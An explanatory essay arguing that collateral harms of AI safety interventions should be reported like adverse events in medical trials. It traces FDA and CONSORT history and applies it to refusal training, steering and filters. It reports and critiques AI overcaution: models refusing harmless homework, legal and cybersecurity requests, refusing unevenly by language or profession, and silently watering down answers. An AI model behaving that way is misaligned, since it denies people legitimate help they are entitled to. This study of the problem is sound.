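# Reporting the harms of AI alignment interventions as rigorously as their benefits

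## What is a collateral harm of an alignment intervention?

An alignment intervention is a deliberate change to an AI model or its deployment, meant to make the model's behaviour safer or closer to what people intend. Examples include training a chat model to decline requests for weapons, adjusting its internal signals while it runs, and placing filters around it. A collateral harm is any adverse consequence of such an intervention other than the change its developers wanted. For example, a model trained to refuse to help build pipe bombs might also refuse to explain how fireworks get their colours. The refusal about fireworks is a collateral harm because the developers did not want it and it denies users a harmless explanation.

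Medical researchers have faced the same problem for much longer. A drug that lowers blood pressure can also make people faint, and a doctor cannot judge whether the drug is worth taking if the trial report gives only blood pressure readings. Researchers have had to decide what counts as a harm, what to compare it with and which words to avoid, and most of those decisions also apply to AI models.

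### How developers make a chat model, and where they intervene

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network (a large web of connected numerical units) billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but has no consistent habit of answering questions or declining to answer them.

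The model gets its habits from post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples they have selected. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't, often based on human judgements. They then build the model into a product with features such as a chat window and web access.

Safety fine-tuning uses these same methods, with examples or rewards chosen to make the model safer. Its best-known part is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. As Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, developers collect harmful queries, pair each with a refusal, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. The model then declines new requests that resemble those in the training set.

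Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The activations are the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. An engineer looks for a direction in them that is associated with some behaviour, for instance by comparing the activations on flattering and unflattering texts, and then adds that direction to the activations. This changes *h* to *h* + α*v*, where *h* is the activations, *v* is the direction and α is the strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation of several steering methods, found that both the intended effect and the unwanted ones generally grow as α rises. A measurement of either therefore means little unless it is taken at the operating point, the strength at which someone would use the method.

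Filters operate outside the model. Anthropic runs automated checks called classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models. When a request falls in a restricted area, such as building malware, the system usually passes it to a less capable model, though it blocks some requests outright. The stronger model keeps all its abilities, but the user can't use them for those requests.

### What counts as a harm

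In *Better Reporting of Harms in Randomized Trials*, Ioannidis, Evans and colleagues (2004) defined harms as "the totality of possible adverse consequences of an intervention or therapy". They called harms the direct opposite of benefits and insisted that the two be compared. They were writing for CONSORT, the group behind the standard checklist for trial reports. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) kept the definition when they revised the guidance in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*.

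This broad definition includes both unexpected harms and minor ones. Dry mouth in a patient counts, as does a model's needless warning paragraph above a cake recipe, although that harm won't carry much weight.

When a developer changes a model, other people bear any harm that results, unlike with a drug, which harms the person who takes it. "The model got worse at arithmetic" is shorthand for harm to the people who relied on its arithmetic.

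In clinical trials, an adverse event is a harmful occurrence during or after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. To judge whether the treatment is responsible, trialists compare how often the event occurs with and without it. Similarly, a model that refuses a harmless question after safety fine-tuning may have refused it before, too. Only a comparator, here the same model without the intervention, can settle that. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which presents a method for spreading a model's safety training more evenly through its network, makes this comparison. The method slightly raised over-refusal (declining or evading requests that the model should have answered) in one small model, Gemma-2-2B-IT. In the other models, the rate stayed level or fell slightly.

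How researchers look for harms also matters. In what Junqueira and colleagues call systematic assessment, researchers test every participant for a named harm with a defined instrument, such as the Insomnia Severity Index for insomnia. The equivalent for a model is to ask it the same thousand harmless questions before and after an intervention. The alternative is to wait for people to report harms themselves, as when researchers read complaints on a forum. Complaints are still useful because they reveal harms that nobody thought to test for.

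### Two words to avoid

The trial guidelines advise authors against using "safety" to describe results about harm. Ioannidis and colleagues say the word properly means substantive evidence that harm is absent, but authors often use it when they merely lack evidence of harm, perhaps because they never looked. In 2003 they searched the titles of 375,143 entries in a register of trials. "Safety" appeared in 23,415 titles and "harm" or "harms" in 337, of which only five were trial reports or abstracts that used the word in the relevant sense. Junqueira and colleagues add that "effective and safe" can stand in for a private judgement by the trialists or the sponsor that the benefits outweighed the harms, which does not mean there were no harms.

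In AI, the word "safety" causes extra confusion because it also names the benefit. In a paper on refusal training, "improved safety" usually means that the model gives fewer harmful answers. This can be true even if the model has also stopped giving first-aid advice. The name "safety fine-tuning" describes what the developers hoped for, not necessarily what they achieved.

"Side effect" has a different fault. Some side effects are welcome, so the term doesn't identify a harm, and "side" makes the effect sound secondary. Patient representatives who helped with the 2022 revision thought the term played harms down. Steering researchers use it often, and sometimes it fits. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracks shifts across 67 behaviours whether or not they are harmful, though someone still has to judge which ones are. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*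 (2026) uses the blunter "collateral damage" and calls for transparent reporting of it.

### Four kinds of collateral harm

Collateral harms fall into four rough groups: the model refuses harmless requests, it loses abilities, its other behaviours shift, or the damage affects only some users. These groups overlap, since refusals can also affect some users more than others.

Refusing a harmless request is the easiest collateral harm to picture. A parent asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and the model declines because the question mentions poisonous gas. Xue and colleagues trace this to the training pairs, in which harmful queries also contain harmless wording, so the model learns to refuse in response to both. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) likewise describes safety-tuned models as vulnerable to shallow cues. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic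 wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith say that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe". They list several over-cautious habits, including doing a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. That may be worse than an open refusal, because the user has no reason to look elsewhere.

Safety fine-tuning can make a model lose an ability without making it refuse. For example, a model that could work out the monthly payment on a car loan before fine-tuning might still answer afterwards but get the sum wrong. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the loss of ability or usefulness that comes with making a model safer.

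Shifts in other behaviours are harder to anticipate. For example, a model steered to flatter customers less might also start contradicting customers who are right. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports that such side effects were widespread in three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and often asymmetric, so steering behaviour A may strengthen B while steering B weakens A. Askell and Carlsmith worry that training a model on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional, could also teach it that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first. They offer this as an illustration of Anthropic's present understanding and do not support it with an experiment.

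A collateral harm may affect only some users. For example, a defence lawyer who mentions the job when asking for a summary of an assault case might get a refusal that an anonymous user would not. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) reports roughly this effect. Four small open-weight models received 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, with and without an opening line in which the user claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs without the line and 69.0% with it, but its refusal rate in German rose only from 25.6% to 28.5%. Apertus 8B's rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French, but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. The other two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, refused almost nothing either way.

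Computer security shows a similar pattern. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a contest in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive and uselessly generic answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of prompts about hardening a system against attack and none about reading logs. They also refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had authorisation, against 11.6% of the others. Newer models may well behave differently, but an average over all users would not have shown this pattern in the 2024 models.

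A model may refuse a request in one language and accept the same request in another. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that false refusals of requests to rewrite hateful text in a clean form were substantially more common in Spanish.

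The research on lawyers and network defenders established that refusal is uneven, but neither team ran the same model with and without its safety training, so it remains unclear how much of the unevenness the training caused. Campbell and colleagues found that the model they class as safety-focused refused about three times as often as the open-weight one (19.5% against 6.6%). This suggests that the training contributed, but the two models differ in many other ways.

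### The pathogen and the homework question

If a developer trains a model so that it can no longer explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the lost ability might well show up on a microbiology exam, but losing it is the benefit the developer wanted. If the model also can't help a pupil with a homework question on why some vaccines contain a live virus, that loss is a collateral harm, because the developer did not intend it. Both losses come from the same training and perhaps the same mechanism, so one has to know the developer's aim to tell them apart; looking inside the model is not enough. Similarly, blood thinners are meant to stop blood from clotting, but a patient who bleeds for an hour from a shaving cut has still been harmed.

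The working scientist falls between the weapon-maker and the pupil. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, so a request from a vaccine laboratory can look just like one from a weapons programme. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to refuse serious help with biological weapons even to someone who probably wants it for vaccine research, because the risk of helping the wrong person is too high. This harms the researcher, but the refusal is part of the declared aim, so the harm is a downside of the intended change, and a fair report would mention it.

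Move the aim and the bookkeeping moves with it:

| What the model no longer does | If the aim was "no practical help with growing dangerous pathogens" | If the aim was "no help with professional virology, toxicology or molecular design" |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen | Intended | Intended |
| Help a chemist design a harmless drug molecule | Collateral harm | Intended, at a cost to the chemist |
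| Explain a blood test result to a patient | Collateral harm | Collateral harm |
| Help with vaccine homework | Collateral harm | Collateral harm |

A harmless request that a developer knowingly blocks still seems to count as a collateral harm, because a harm can be foreseen without being intended. Junqueira and colleagues regard all harms as unintended by definition, yet some are expected: cancer doctors know that chemotherapy will make many patients lose their hair. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and said it did so intentionally. It distinguishes clearly harmful content, dual-use content (useful for good or ill), a "safety margin" of very probably harmless content that the filter blocks anyway, and clearly benign content. Anthropic calls blocked requests in the margin, such as a homework question, false positives, which suggests that refusing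 them was not the aim. The filter's purpose was to deny help to people who might build weapons. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter, which in its tests cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%, but it said Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

This works only if the developer states the aim beforehand. Otherwise, a company that finds its model has become bad at chemistry can claim that it meant to target chemistry. Trialists guard against this by defining outcomes in a protocol before the trial starts, and Junqueira and colleagues ask them to do so for harms as well as benefits. A stated aim can still be too broad. If the aim were "block all biology", refusing a biology homework question would not count as a harm. But readers could at least see how broad the aim was and object to it.

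### Benefit-only reporting

Benefit-only reporting means publishing how far an intervention achieved its aim while leaving out, or mentioning only vaguely, what it damaged. Here is an invented example, a results table for a new kind of refusal training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model answered | 12% | 3% |

The result looks good, and it may be entirely accurate. A reader still can't tell from it:

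- how many harmless requests the model now refuses (a model that refused everything would score 0%, better than this one);
- whether it has become worse at mathematics, programming or plain writing;
- whether it has become blunter, more evasive or more inclined to flatter;
- which users lost the most, by language or by profession;
- what took the place of the harmful answers, since a clear refusal and a string of nonsense lower the figure equally;
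- how many requests the researchers tried, and whether they tested the model at the setting that users will get;
- whether anyone looked for harms and found none, or never looked.

The missing numbers can change whether the training seems worthwhile. For example, two models that both fit the table might each receive 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. In both, the training prevents nine harmful answers, reducing them from 12 to 3. Refusals of harmless requests rise from 2% to 3% in one model, which is 99 more refusals, and from 2% to 30% in the other, which is 2,772 more. Preventing nine harmful answers might justify even 2,772 more refusals if those answers were instructions for a bioweapon, but probably wouldn't if they were rude poems. The table doesn't distinguish those cases either.

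The more common temptation is to mention a harm vaguely, because that feels like disclosure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that government testers found the company's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", and acknowledges that a new classifier flags harmless requests "more often" during routine coding and debugging. A programmer can't tell from "more often" whether to expect one interruption a month or ten a day.

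A single table can report both benefits and harms. *Addition by Subtraction* compares defence methods this way, with columns for successful attacks, over-refusal and general usefulness. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of models in African languages, shows why one column for harmless requests may not be enough. Refusal rates did not differ clearly between English and the African languages, but off-target or incoherent answers, which were counted separately, were more common in the African languages.

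## How did medicine come to require reports of harm?

In the United States, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required drugs to meet standards of strength and purity, but manufacturers did not have to send the government any information before selling them (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). Over the following century, usually after something had gone wrong, legislators and journal editors added requirements to look for harms and then to publish them.

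### Proof of safety: the 1938 act

Patients had safely taken sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as tablets and powder. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Nobody tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require anyone to. The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

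Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons, but they had the power to do so only because the product was mislabeled. The company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Selling an untested poison was legal, and Ballentine writes that the FDA could not have seized the product if the company had called it a "solution".

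Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year, requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. They generally did not have to show that it worked. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the agency sometimes did demand proof that a drug worked if it was for a deadly disease that already had an effective treatment, because it considered giving a patient a worthless drug instead to be unsafe. The act also let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not intervene within 60 days.

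### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1956. It was soon sold in more than 40 countries, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the company had little clinical evidence and no adequate data on long-term toxicity. By the autumn of 1961, health officials abroad had linked the drug to clusters of phocomelia, a normally rare birth defect in which a baby's hands grow directly from the shoulders and the feet from the hips. Thousands of cases occurred worldwide.

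The 1938 act gave Kelsey grounds to refuse. But Merrell had already sent the drug to 1,200 American physicians without the FDA's knowledge, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, and the agency found 17 cases of birth defects in the country. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mostly about drug prices and extravagant advertising. After thalidomide, he reintroduced his bill with provisions the FDA had drafted, and both houses passed it unanimously in October 1962.

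The best-known provision of the U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* concerns benefit. It requires a manufacturer to supply "substantial evidence", from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", that a drug has the effect its label claims. The amendments also required the FDA to actively approve each drug, instead of allowing it by letting a deadline pass. When the FDA reviewed the drugs that had come onto the market since 1938, it judged about a third of them ineffective.

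Section 103 deals with harm after a drug goes on sale. It requires manufacturers to keep records and report to the government in whatever form the regulations prescribe. The FDA describes these as records of adverse events, although the statute uses the broader phrase "data relating to clinical experience". The records and reports were meant to help officials decide whether to withdraw a drug's approval, and a company that repeatedly failed to report could lose its approval for that reason alone.

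Companies sent these reports to the regulator, but Section 103 did not require them to publish the reports. A doctor choosing between two drugs therefore still relied largely on labels, journal articles and advertisements, though advertisements now had to include accurate information about side effects.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Reports from individual doctors can expose a harm like phocomelia, which is so rare that a cluster of cases stands out. They are much worse at exposing a drug that makes a common event more common. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) found a harm of that kind in drugs that had the effect doctors prescribed them for.

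Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, in which the heart's left ventricle contracts before it has filled. These patients are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism: extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. So it seemed that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine did suppress them. The 1962 standard didn't require companies to test whether this also saved lives, because it applies only to the effect claimed for a drug, and a company could claim that its drug suppressed irregular beats without claiming that it prolonged life.

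Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes a pilot study that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began in 1982. The study compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients, too few to show whether any of the drugs affected deaths. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 100 patients. At the death rates CAST later found, about eight patients would have died in a drug group and three in the placebo group, a difference that chance alone could produce.

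CAST enrolled people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Each patient first took one or more of the drugs openly while doctors looked for one that worked. A drug counted as working if it cut extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, according to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. By 30 March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) had responded. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to receive a drug or a placebo. Because everyone in the placebo group had also responded to a drug, the groups differed, apart from chance, only in whether they kept taking it.

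*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients who took the drugs. The board monitoring the trial was surprised, according to a contemporary editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The researchers stopped both drugs and continued with moricizine alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that this second phase aimed to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmia. The researchers ended it early too, because patients on moricizine were dying at a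 higher rate than those on placebo.

The count of extra beats was a surrogate measure, meaning a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they really care about, usually because it is quicker to get. A portable heart monitor can count extra beats within a day or so, whereas counting deaths took CAST ten months and well over a thousand patients. A surrogate can mislead whenever a treatment also affects the real outcome by some other route, and these drugs evidently did. (The share of harmful requests that a chat model refuses is a surrogate too. It stands in for harm to people.)

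Without a placebo group, the harm would have been almost impossible to detect. Some heart attack survivors die anyway, so 56 deaths among 730 of them could easily have been attributed to the disease. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and perhaps one without. Many of the deaths were from arrhythmia, so a doctor might well have concluded that the patient had needed more of the drug.

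Fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups. A trial that recorded only those events and the suppressed heartbeats, but not deaths, would have made the drugs look successful.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts the usual lesson drawn from the affair, that statistics from trials beat reasoning about mechanisms, with an argument by Holman. Holman sees the affair as a case of massive bias from drug company sponsorship, and thinks it can't settle which kind of evidence is better. The dispute is about why doctors believed in the drugs and doesn't change the death counts.

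Doctors can also apply a finding of harm too broadly. The 1989 report said it was unknown whether the result applied to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied it to several other heart conditions without direct evidence.

Surrogates remained in use after CAST. In 1992 the FDA formalised "accelerated approval", which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease on an encouraging sign such as a shrinking tumour. This seems reasonable, since someone dying of cancer may not have time to wait for survival figures, but it depends on the manufacturer later checking whether patients actually benefit. Meadows notes that the FDA makes this check a condition of approval.

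### The 2007 act and its tables

Even if a trial now detected a harm and its sponsor reported it to the FDA, readers of the medical literature might never learn of it. Congress addressed this in the *Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007*, which required sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the National Library of Medicine's public registry.

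Even here, the requirement to report benefits came before the requirement to report harms. *FDA Amendments Act (FDAAA), Section 801* (2008) lists the "basic results" that the registry had to include within a year: a description of the participants, a table of primary and secondary outcomes, a contact, and a note of any agreement that restricted the researchers from discussing their results. The list did not include a table of adverse events, so a harm had to appear only if the researchers had chosen it as an outcome.

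Congress gave the health secretary 18 months to write a regulation on reporting adverse events. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a default set of tables would become compulsory if no regulation existed 24 months after 27 September 2007. None did, so the default took effect in September 2009. The government published the regulation, NIH's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), seven years later.

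The default consists of two tables. One lists all serious adverse events, broadly those that threaten life or bodily function. The other lists other adverse events only if they "exceed a frequency of 5 percent within any arm" of the trial, where an arm is one of the groups being compared. Both tables include anticipated and unanticipated events, group them by organ system, and give numbers for each arm so readers can compare the arms.

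The 2016 regulation added a third table, for deaths from any cause, as the National Library of Medicine's *Adverse Events Introduction* explains. A count of such deaths had shown that encainide and flecainide were harmful.

Sponsors normally have a year after a trial ends to post their results. If the FDA has not yet approved the drug, they can wait until 30 days after approval, and a manufacturer seeking approval for a new use can delay for up to two years. Federal agencies must check that researchers have posted their results before releasing the rest of a grant. If a sponsor fails to post, the registry must carry a notice of the violation. Congress prescribed rather mild wording for the notice, which states that the omission "may or may not have any bearing on the accuracy" of the entry.

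### What journals ask for: CONSORT from 2001 to 2025

Doctors are more likely to read a journal article than a registry entry. In 1996, researchers and editors published the first version of CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for journal articles that report trials. It has no legal force and depends on journals to apply it.

The 2001 version had 22 items, and one of them, item 19, asked for "all important adverse events or side effects in each intervention group". Authors could decide for themselves what was important. The CONSORT group met that September to discuss the shortcoming, and in 2004 Ioannidis and colleagues published ten recommendations. Authors should:

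1. state in the title or abstract that the trial collected data on harms;
2. say in the introduction that it addressed harms as well as benefits;
3. list the adverse events and define each one;
4. explain how and when they collected the information, and how they decided what had caused an event;
5. describe how they planned to analyse it;
6. report, for each group, who withdrew because of harms;
7. give the number of participants behind each analysis;
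8. give the absolute risk of each type of event in each group, by severity;
9. describe any analyses of subgroups;
10. discuss benefits and harms in a balanced way.

The fourth recommendation matters more than it may seem, as Ioannidis and colleagues illustrate with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can cause stomach ulcers. Trials comparing newer, gentler versions with the older drugs reported more than ten times as many ulcers as earlier trials comparing the older drugs with placebo. The newer trials found more ulcers because they examined everyone regularly with an endoscope and used a broader definition of "ulcer".

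Keeping the recommendations in a separate document was a practical weakness. Junqueira and colleagues report that more than 500 journals endorsed the main checklist, but only a small fraction of them endorsed its extensions. They also found that reporting had improved only slightly since 2004. Some of the recommendations also combined several demands. For the 2022 revision, the group therefore wrote harms into the main checklist. Two rounds of surveys drew 211 and then 92 respondents, and 18 people met in Edmonton. The group then modified 13 items, mostly by adding a phrase such as "benefits and harms", and created three new ones.

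The changes are small and call for authors to report harms as they already report benefits. For instance, the old checklist called for the number of participants analysed for the primary outcome, and the new one also calls for the number analysed for harms. The accompanying guidance also covers run-in periods, in which researchers give everyone the drug, drop those who react badly, and then randomly assign the rest. Because this can make a drug look safer than it is, Junqueira and colleagues want authors to report harms from the run-in too. CAST had a similar phase, so its comparison and the figures in the table above leave out patients who could not tolerate the drugs.

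Under the first new item, 6c, authors should describe whether and how they identified outcomes they had not planned to measure, and how they chose which to report. Researchers testing a sedative, for example, would not plan to measure the length of babies' arms. Such harms emerge from what participants happen to mention, which depends on what they are asked. The guidance suggests printing the question word for word or attaching the blank form, and stating when participants could answer.

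Because space in an article is limited, item 17a2 allows authors to omit outcomes they measured, whether benefits or harms. But they should explain in the article why they omitted each one and say where readers can find the data.

Under item 17c, authors who observed no harms should report zero events, so that readers know someone checked for them. Junqueira and colleagues reproduce a table from a trial of dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug, that includes a row for Fournier's gangrene, a severe infection of the genital area. The row shows zero cases in each group, and each group had more than 3,000 patients. Reporting a zero also lets anyone who later combines several trials include that trial in the total.

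*CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) replaced the main checklist with one of 30 items and added parts of the harms extension. Two items deal specifically with harms. Item 15 covers the methods used to define and assess them, and item 27 covers the results, which should include "all harms or unintended events in each group". The equivalent item in the 2010 version covered only *important* harms, so authors no longer choose which harms are important enough to report.

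The request to report zeros became part of the explanation of item 27 in the EQUATOR Network's *Harms*, rather than an item of its own. It applies to harms that researchers looked for systematically. According to the same explanation, researchers should also report the number of deaths in each group and the number of people who withdrew because of harms. The explanation's model table, from a trial of malaria drugs in pregnancy, includes a row for rash with no cases in one group, two in another and none in the third.

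### The 5% threshold

US law would not require the sponsor to include that row for rash on ClinicalTrials.gov unless the rash was serious, because two cases among several hundred women is far below the 5% threshold. The guidelines advise against such thresholds. Ioannidis and colleagues had already named them as poor practice in 2004, Junqueira and colleagues "strongly recommend that thresholds are not applied", and the explanation of item 27 strongly discourages them.

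The trouble with a threshold is that it selects events for being common, when the reader wants to know whether the drug made them more common. Junqueira and colleagues reprint results from a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, with about 4,700 patients in each group:

| | Albiglutide | Placebo | Above 5% in either group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions at the injection site | 1.8% | 0.6% | No |
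| Kidney impairment | 5.9% | 6.8% | Yes |

A sponsor could leave injection-site reactions out of the table as long as none was serious, even though they were about three times as common with the drug, but would have to list kidney impairment, which was slightly less common with the drug. Labels can also affect which harms must be listed. If researchers record the same skin problem under three different names, each for 2% of patients, none of the three reaches the threshold, although 6% of patients may have had the problem.

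The arrhythmia deaths and cardiac arrests in CAST, at 4.5%, would have fallen below a 5% reporting threshold. The law would still have required reporting them, because the threshold does not apply to serious events. Only milder harms can therefore go unreported, but these can matter a good deal when the people taking a drug are healthy or will take it for years.

The law and the guidelines don't strictly contradict each other. The law sets a minimum for a public registry, and Congress may have wanted tables that patients could read, since it asked for information that was "useful and not misleading". Junqueira and colleagues instead handle length by asking for a summary in the article and every harm in a supplement. A researcher who does that can satisfy both the law and the guideline, whereas copying the registry table into the article satisfies only the law.

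## Why did medical trials go on reporting mainly benefits?

*Completeness of safety reporting in randomized trials* (Ioannidis and Lau, 2001) surveyed 192 drug trials with about 130,000 patients in seven areas of medicine. It was published the same year CONSORT gained its first item on adverse events. Of the trial articles, 39% adequately defined the severity of adverse effects, 29% adequately defined the severity of abnormal laboratory results, and 46% stated how often patients had stopped treatment because of each kind of toxic effect. The median space for harms was 0.3 of a page, about the same as for the authors' names and affiliations.

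Articles about medical trials often omit harms that appear in other documents about the same trial, so a short account of harms doesn't show that the researchers had little to report. Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, gathered 28 studies that compared published articles with unpublished sources, such as registry entries and the long reports that drug companies write for regulators. Where both documents described the same trial, a median of 46% of the published ones contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. In the studies that counted individual events, someone who read only the articles would have missed between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%. The gap may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because researchers who find a large gap are more likely to publish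 it. Most of the studies also covered only one drug or class of drugs.

In *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013) took a random sample of drug trials with results in the registry and found that half had no journal article. In the 202 trials for which they could compare both sources, the number of serious adverse events in each group appeared in 99% of the registry entries and 63% of the articles.

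Authors were careless about benefits too. When the main outcome was a measurement such as blood pressure, 96% of the registry entries showed how widely patients' results varied, but only 64% of the articles did. Still, 90% of those articles gave the average result. (Riveros and colleagues included only articles that presented the main outcome, so they can't show how often authors leave out a benefit altogether.)

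### Did the guidelines help?

Reporting guidelines helped only a little. Junqueira and colleagues reviewed 13 reviews covering 522 trials and found that harms reporting had improved slightly since 2004. Depending on the item, between 9% and 69% of the trials reported the information recommended in the 2004 guideline.

How well trials report harms varies widely between fields. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) compared seven reviews of almost 800 trials. None of 41 trials of blood pressure treatments adequately defined their adverse events, whereas 59% of 102 drug trials in five leading general journals did. Benefits and harms were discussed in a balanced way in 5% of the blood pressure trials and 83% of the drug trials in general journals.

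Some of that variation probably comes from the reviewers. In *Inadequate Reporting of Harm From Randomized Clinical Trials in Top Medical Publications*, Zheng, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked at 175 placebo-controlled drug trials from 2022 and 2023 in the same five journals and found that only 45% discussed the balance of benefits and harms. The journals may have got worse, but it seems more likely that the two teams defined "discussing the balance" differently. One of the earlier seven teams skipped the item because they thought it too vague to assess objectively. Zheng and colleagues' other findings depend less on judgement. For example, 71% of the articles did not mention how the researchers had collected information about patients' symptoms.

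*Reporting of side-effects in clinical trials of psilocybin-assisted psychotherapy*, a review of 24 trials of the drug in magic mushrooms, found that median adherence to the 2004 recommendations was 50% and suggested that reporting had improved over time.

The American registry rules improved the registry more than the articles. *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (Camasso, Herring and colleagues, 2026) studied 92 trials involving knee replacements. Among the 32 that began after the 2017 regulation took effect, 31 gave the number of deaths in the registry, but only seven did so in the article. Most of the articles that omitted the number had left out a zero, since 28 of the 32 registry entries recorded no deaths, but a surgeon who read only the article would still have to guess whether anyone had died.

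*Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* (Strikić and Pranić, 2026) found that the number of different serious adverse events differed between the article and the registry in 49 of 68 trials of COVID-19 treatments. The registry listed more in 33 trials and fewer in six. Some mismatches may be innocent, because Strikić and Pranić counted a discrepancy even when authors had grouped several events in one place and listed them separately in the other.

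### What kept harms out of the articles

Some harms go unreported because researchers never discover them, and others are known but never published. The gap that Golder and colleagues found between documents from the same trial must arise at publication, because somebody had already recorded the events. Undiscovered harms also matter, but comparing documents can't reveal a harm that nobody recorded.

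Researchers usually choose the size of a trial to detect the benefit they hope for. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* acknowledges that most trials are therefore too small, and too short, to estimate harms adequately. Phillips, Hazell and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 184 drug trials from four leading journals and gave the example of a trial of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots. In that trial, 14 patients on the drug (16.7%) and 19 on placebo (21.8%) had at least one adverse event. The trial's investigators concluded that there was no significant increase. But with 171 patients, the trial had only a 13% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The confidence interval ran from 17 percentage points fewer patients with adverse events on clopidogrel to 6.6 points more, so a considerable increase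 remained possible.

There is good evidence that trials are too small to detect many harms, but that doesn't explain why harms went unreported. A small trial can still report how many people fainted in each group, and Ioannidis and colleagues regard plain counts as perfectly appropriate for most trials.

Short follow-up hides harms that take time to appear. Half of the trials that Phillips and colleagues reviewed lasted a year or less, although people may take a drug for a chronic illness for decades. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that some investigators stop recording events when treatment ends or 30 days later, and that surgical trials often capture only what goes wrong during the operation. Such a trial would miss an infection that develops around a new knee two months later. This evidence doesn't show how many harms trials miss as a result.

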